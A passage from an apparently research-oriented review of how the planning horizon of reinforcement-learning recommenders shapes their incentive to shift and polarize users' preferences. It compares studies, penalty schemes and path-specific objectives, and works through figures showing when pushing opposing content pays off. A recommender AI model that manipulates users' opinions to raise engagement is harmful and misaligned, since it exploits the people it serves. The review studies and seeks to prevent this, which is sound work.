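| 1.02 | 0.008 | 39 | 0.97 |
| 1.05 | 0.02 | 17 | 0.94 |
| 1.1 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.79 |

In a 30-step episode, any average factor above about 1.026 makes influence worthwhile. The recommender therefore polarizes this user without a finely tuned factor, although the threshold does depend on the factor's exact value.

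Moderate users are slightly easier targets. At a factor of 1.1, showing the moderate-left user an opposing item loses only 0.2 clicks at first and gains 0.03 clicks at each later step, so it is worthwhile over a horizon of at least eight recommendations.

Because repeated pushes compound, seven right-wing items at a factor of 1.1 bring the strong-left user to the maximum of 0.75. If the recommender knew her type from the start, showing those seven first and left-wing items afterwards would get 17.95 clicks over the episode, compared with 12 for left-wing items alone. Kasirzadeh and Evans observed a polarizing phase that lasted about a quarter of the episode, which is close to seven items. Their result is consistent with a factor near 1.1 but doesn't establish it.

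### Why a crude baseline did almost as well

Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a simple baseline policy that recommends at random for the first ten steps and then always uses the source with the highest click rate so far. Its total reward was similar to the trained recommender's. They conclude that a policy can earn about as much without exploiting influence, but that Q-learning still converges to the unsafe policy.

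The baseline also polarizes partisan users, though by accident, because about a third of its ten random items come from the opposing source. At a factor of 1.1, and assuming it then picks the correct source, it gets about 13.3 clicks from the strong-left user. It would get only ten if opposing items had no effect on her. A recommender that shows her left-wing and centrist items for seven steps, then right-wing items for seven and left-wing items for 16, gets about 14.5.

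On these figures, the similar rewards show that planned influence adds little to what random exploration already achieves in this environment, not that influence is unnecessary for high engagement. A fairer comparison would be with the best policy that never shows opposing items, even by chance. That policy would show left-wing and centrist items for seven steps and only left-wing items for 23, and would earn about 11 clicks from the strong-left user.

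### Myopic and long-horizon recommenders compared

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) varied only the horizon. They trained one recommender with γ = 0 and another with γ = 0.99, using the same reinforcement learning method and setup for both. Their simulated interaction histories are only ten steps long, so γ = 0.99 barely discounts, and a reward nine steps ahead keeps 91% of its weight.

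In the model, preferences and items are directions on a circle. Engagement with an item is 1 if it points the same way as the user's preference, 0 if it is at a right angle and −1 if it points the opposite way. Users' preferences start near 130°. At each step, the recommender chooses one of six mixtures of content, and the user picks an item from that mixture, favouring those she likes.

Users also drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. A user who sees mostly one kind of content expects more of it and tends to develop a taste for it.

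The opportunity for influence comes from differences in how consistently users choose. Users near 270° pick what they like much more reliably than users elsewhere, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. There is a weaker peak in reliability at 80°. Carroll and colleagues designed the environment so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to influence users.

The long-horizon recommender moved users strongly towards 270° and concentrated them there. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but much less. With random content, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted towards 80°. The myopic recommender's effect is preference drift, and the difference between the two recommenders is the effect of the longer horizon.

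### Penalizing preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues also scored each recommender by how much users would have liked the same items under two other sets of preferences: the ones they started with and the "natural" ones they would have developed with random content. A recommender that changes users' preferences a lot can score well on their current preferences and badly on the other two.

They turned these scores into a penalty. For each baseline, the penalty is the engagement under current preferences minus the engagement under baseline preferences. If ν₁ and ν₂ are the penalty weights for initial and natural preferences, the objective at each step becomes

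(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × current engagement + ν₁ × engagement under initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement under natural preferences.

The three terms had equal weight, with ν₁ and ν₂ both set to one-third. If ν₁ and ν₂ summed to 1, the objective would no longer include engagement under current preferences.

| Total over an episode | Myopic, γ = 0 | Long horizon, γ = 0.99 | Myopic with penalty | Long horizon with penalty |
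|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement under current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but users came to choose items that they would originally have liked no more than random ones. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender stayed closer to both baselines than the myopic one did. Planning ahead therefore increased preference shifts when the objective rewarded them and reduced them when it penalized them.

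Carroll and colleagues describe the penalty as reducing engagement slightly. Engagement is 30% lower than with the unpenalized long-horizon recommender, a loss few commercial operators would call slight, and 8% lower than with the unpenalized myopic recommender.

The sum also favors the penalized recommenders, because they trained on it. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two unpenalized recommenders, since neither trained on the scores under initial or natural preferences.

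A real operator can't read preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from what users saw and chose. The method assumes that the operator knows how preferences translate into choices. The penalized recommender trained with this learned user model had a true sum of 15.52, close to the 16.05 above.

The learned model was less reliable at detecting harm. An unpenalized long-horizon recommender trained on it had a true sum of 3.36, but the learned model scored it at 7.17. The model also scored the unpenalized recommender from the table at 2.05 under natural preferences, when the true score was −1.09. That is about the same as the myopic recommender's true score of 2.01. The learned model still ranked the penalized recommenders above the unpenalized ones, but an auditor who relied on its absolute scores could have missed most of the influence.

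The choice of baseline matters too. Random content moves users towards 80°, so penalizing departures from natural preferences encourages the recommender to let that drift happen. Penalizing departures from initial preferences discourages any change, including changes that users would welcome. Carroll and colleagues combine the two penalties because both baselines are imperfect.

### Removing the path through preferences

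Shortening the horizon removes every delayed reward from the objective. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives aim to remove only the rewards that a recommendation earns by changing the user's preferences. The designer marks some parts of the user's state as delicate, and training counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through those parts. For a recommender, training scores later items as if the user's preferences had followed a baseline course.

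Under a path-specific objective, showing the strong-left user a right-wing item still loses 0.3 clicks, but each later left-wing item counts as 0.4 clicks instead of 0.44. The later clicks therefore never make up for the loss, whether the episode lasts 30 steps or 3,000.

The recommender could still plan ahead to find out what a user likes. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's population, each source has an average click probability of 0.22 for a user of unknown type. If the recommender knew the type, it could choose the best source and raise that probability to 0.36. Over 30 recommendations, knowing the type would add up to 4.2 clicks. A path-specific objective rewards the recommender for using a few early steps to learn the type, because the gain comes through its record of the user and not through a change in her preferences. A myopic recommender learns from the clicks it happens to get, but it never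 accepts a lower chance of a click to learn more.

Removing the path can also remove good incentives. In the clickbait example, a longer horizon protects the user's trust. If the designer marks trust as delicate and holds it at its baseline level, every piece of clickbait counts as 0.8 clicks and every news item as 0.5. Clickbait then scores higher at every step, although the real user stops clicking after the first piece. The designer might therefore want to mark political opinions as delicate but not trust. To do so, the designer must judge which parts of a person a recommender may try to influence, and that judgement can't be derived from the mathematics.

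A path-specific recommender, like a myopic one, can still change users' tastes as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues' penalty goes further by rewarding the recommender for keeping users close to a baseline, but this gives the recommender a reason to control their preferences, which a path-specific objective avoids.

Both approaches need an estimate of how preferences would have developed otherwise. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise this problem for a related proposal to reward a recommender according to a model of the user's preferences instead of her clicks. If she becomes interested in politics for reasons of her own, an outdated model would still rate political items as unwelcome. A fixed baseline would cause the same problem under a path-specific objective.

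### Prediction in models of public opinion

Control engineers study a similar question with models in which people respond to one another as well as to a feed. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) compares a recommender that plans ahead with one that doesn't. Each person's opinion on a single topic is a number from 0 to 1. At each step, it becomes a weighted average of other people's opinions, the recommended position and the person's initial opinion. The weight on the initial opinion measures stubbornness.

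Both recommenders show everyone the same position, and engagement falls with the squared distance between that position and each person's opinion. The "model-free" recommender shows the current average opinion, which is the best choice for the present step. The predictive recommender has a perfect model of how opinions spread and replans at every step, always looking 50 steps ahead. Neither uses a discount factor.

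Sprenger and colleagues simulated 1,000 random networks of 20 people. The predictive recommender achieved slightly better engagement than the model-free one in every trial. It also changed opinions slightly more. In the most sparsely connected networks, the average person's final opinion differed by only 0.5% from what it would have been without a recommender. The largest change was 92.5% with prediction and 91.6% without it, so planning added little to the most extreme influence.

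Prediction made a larger difference in a hand-built network of six people. One person's opinion was fixed at 0 and had no direct influence on the other five, whose opinions started between 0.59 and 0.83. With prediction, the final engagement cost was 57% lower and the average opinion shift was 24.9% larger. The recommender must show everyone the same position, so it serves the whole group better once the other five have moved towards the person whose opinion is fixed.

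A smaller invented example shows why the myopic recommender does much of this too. One person's opinion is fixed at 0. The other's starts at 0.8 and settles halfway between 0.8 and whatever the recommender shows. The myopic, model-free recommender shows the average of their current opinions, which lowers the second person's opinion and therefore the next average. She ends at 0.53, with a recommendation of 0.27. A recommender that plans ahead by choosing the best permanent position shows 0.16, and she ends at 0.48. Planning moves her 20% further and reduces the engagement cost by 10%.

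These results support the claim that prediction can increase opinion shifts, but they don't show how the shift changes with the length of the prediction. Sprenger and colleagues require every 50-step plan to end at the best permanent state. A shorter plan would lead to the same final opinions if it could reach that state, so changing 50 steps to 20 might alter only the opinions along the way. The comparison is between a recommender that ignores the future and one that aims for the best permanent state.

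Mariano and Frasca (2026) also do not vary the horizon in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*. Their recommender always optimizes over an infinite horizon and can show each person a different position on each topic. The objective rewards agreement between opinions and recommendations and penalizes polarization, departures from the opinions people would hold without recommendations, and excessive exposure.

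They derive a condition on these weights that keeps opinions stable. For one person and one topic, the cost at each moment has the form

−e·x·u + q·x² + r·u²,

where x is the opinion, u is the recommendation, e is the weight on engagement, q is the combined weight of the polarization and departure penalties, and r is the weight on exposure. The cost is positive for every combination of x and u, except when both are zero, only if q > e²/(4r). Doubling the weight on engagement therefore requires four times as large a penalty.

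When the weights don't satisfy this condition, the recommender can have an optimal policy under which opinions grow without limit, or no optimal policy. Mariano and Frasca construct examples of both. So even at a fixed horizon, the balance between engagement and the penalties can determine whether a recommender destabilizes opinions.

Their follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), simulates 20 people with opinions on three topics. It compares recommenders that use information about the whole network with ones that use only part of it, and varies the polarization penalty. All the recommenders guide opinions to the same final state. The horizon is infinite throughout, so the simulation helps show how to design the penalties but not whether a shorter horizon would reduce influence.

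De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give an example of a recommender that doesn't plan ahead. Each user's opinion moves part of the way towards the latest recommendation. The recommender shows the most positive content to users whose opinion is above 0.5 and the most negative content to everyone else. Two groups that start just above and just below 0.5 end up at opposite extremes. Replacing a fifth of the recommendations with random ones keeps the groups closer together.

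The same horizon can split a population or make it uniform, depending on how engagement works. For their comparison of engagement and polarization, De Pasquale and colleagues treat engagement as proportional to the opinion multiplied by the recommendation. Taken literally, this means that a myopic recommender maximizing the product would show everyone the most positive content, and both groups would end up near 1. By contrast, Sprenger and colleagues prove that final opinions under both of their recommenders stay within the range of the initial ones.

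### When a higher discount factor lowers reward

In *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022) found that raising γ reduced total reward, the opposite of what we would expect if planning ahead revealed ways to gain reward by influencing users. They trained a neural network on each of four public datasets of film ratings to predict how a user would rate a film given her history. The network then served as the simulated user for 40 recommendations, with the predicted rating as the reward.

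They varied γ from 0 to 0.99 and kept the other settings fixed. The average reward of the reinforcement learning systems gradually fell as γ rose. A separate comparison gives exact figures for one Q-learning system at its standard setting of γ = 0.95 and for the same system at γ = 0:

| Dataset | Average rating, γ = 0 | Average rating, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| EachMovie | 5.116 | 5.079 |
| MovieLens-1M | 4.680 | 4.689 |
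| MovieLens-20M | 4.536 | 4.483 |
| Netflix | 4.689 | 4.608 |

The greedy version was ahead on three of the four datasets, by less than 2%. Lee and colleagues infer that these datasets contain very little long-term effect for a recommender to exploit.

The decline also suggests that the systems estimated later value badly. Lee and colleagues measured total reward without discounting, so a perfect optimizer with γ near 1 should do about as well as a greedy one, or better. The two would tie if early recommendations had no effect on later ratings. As γ rises, errors in estimating later value have more weight in training, and a dataset without long-run effects offers no gain to offset them.

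To check how much planning could achieve, Lee and colleagues ran a beam search, which builds many sequences of recommendations in parallel and keeps only the ten with the highest reward so far. Greedy selection earned 98.4% to 99.8% of the beam search's reward. They took this as evidence that planning adds little on these datasets.

But a beam search is poorly suited to finding influence that starts with a loss. Some of the datasets contain more than 17,000 films. If at least ten have a higher predicted rating than the film that starts to change a user's taste, the search discards that film at the first step and never finds the later gain. The small gap is therefore stronger evidence against easy gains from planning than against slow influence.

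The data are ratings of films people had mostly chosen for themselves, and they don't record whether someone came back the next week or watched more of the same genre. Lee and colleagues point out that such datasets lack delayed responses, and they recommend checking for long-term effects before using a dataset to test planning. They did not measure whether the recommenders changed preferences. A high-γ recommender could in principle change users' tastes and still get less reward, if it learned its plan from bad estimates.

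Pantea's bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), simulates users whose interest in a topic can rise or fall when they consume an item about it. Pantea trained two Q-learning systems to recommend lists of items. One was SlateQ, developed by Ie and colleagues, which values each item in a list separately. The other treats each list as a single choice. SlateQ earned 10.57% more, but with a moderate discount factor, both systems behaved myopically, failing to give up immediate engagement for a larger total.

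Pantea treats this as a failure to balance short-term and long-term reward, but it could also be the correct solution to the objective. In the worked example with a five-step push, influence is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.956, so a perfect optimizer at γ = 0.9 would look myopic too. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could calculate the best policy for the same γ in a small version of the environment and compare it with the learned policy.

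### An experiment that could locate the threshold

The studies differ both in the horizons they compare and in what they measure:

| Study | Horizons compared | Measure of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | 30 steps only, with γ = 0.999 | Pattern of recommendations |
| Carroll and colleagues | γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 | Change in preferences |
| Sprenger and colleagues | No prediction, and 50 steps with a fixed end state | Change in opinions |
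| Mariano and Frasca | Infinite only | Stability of opinions |
| Lee and colleagues | γ from 0 to 0.99 | None |

Krueger and colleagues varied how often an outer loop selected learners, not how far ahead each learner planned. Carroll and colleagues tested two values of γ, and the threshold could lie anywhere in the wide gap between them. Lee and colleagues tried values throughout that gap, but their data showed little sign of long-run effects, and they did not track preferences.

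Kasirzadeh and Evans's environment would suit a fuller test, because a researcher could retrain the same recommender with episodes of different lengths. For the strong-left user, with a factor of exactly 1.1 and a recommender that knows her type, the best policies would be:

| Length of episode | Right-wing items shown first | Expected clicks | Expected clicks from left-wing items only |
|---|---|---|---|
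| 8 | 0 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.62 | 3.60 |
| 10 | 2 | 4.07 | 4.00 |
| 12 | 3 | 5.09 | 4.80 |
| 15 | 6 | 6.98 | 6.00 |
| 30 | 7 | 17.95 | 12.00 |

With a horizon of eight recommendations, influencing the user is not worthwhile, but with a horizon of 15, influence reaches nearly its full extent. A recommender that first has to identify the user's type would probably need a somewhat longer horizon before it started to influence the user.

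A learner might also miss the exact threshold. At nine recommendations, the best policy gets only 0.02 more clicks per episode than showing left-wing items throughout. Clicks vary so much by chance that a direct comparison would need about 42,000 episodes of each policy for the difference to be twice its standard error. At 15 recommendations, about 25 episodes of each would be enough. A recommender with a horizon of nine or ten recommendations could therefore start to influence users only after more training, with no change to its horizon.
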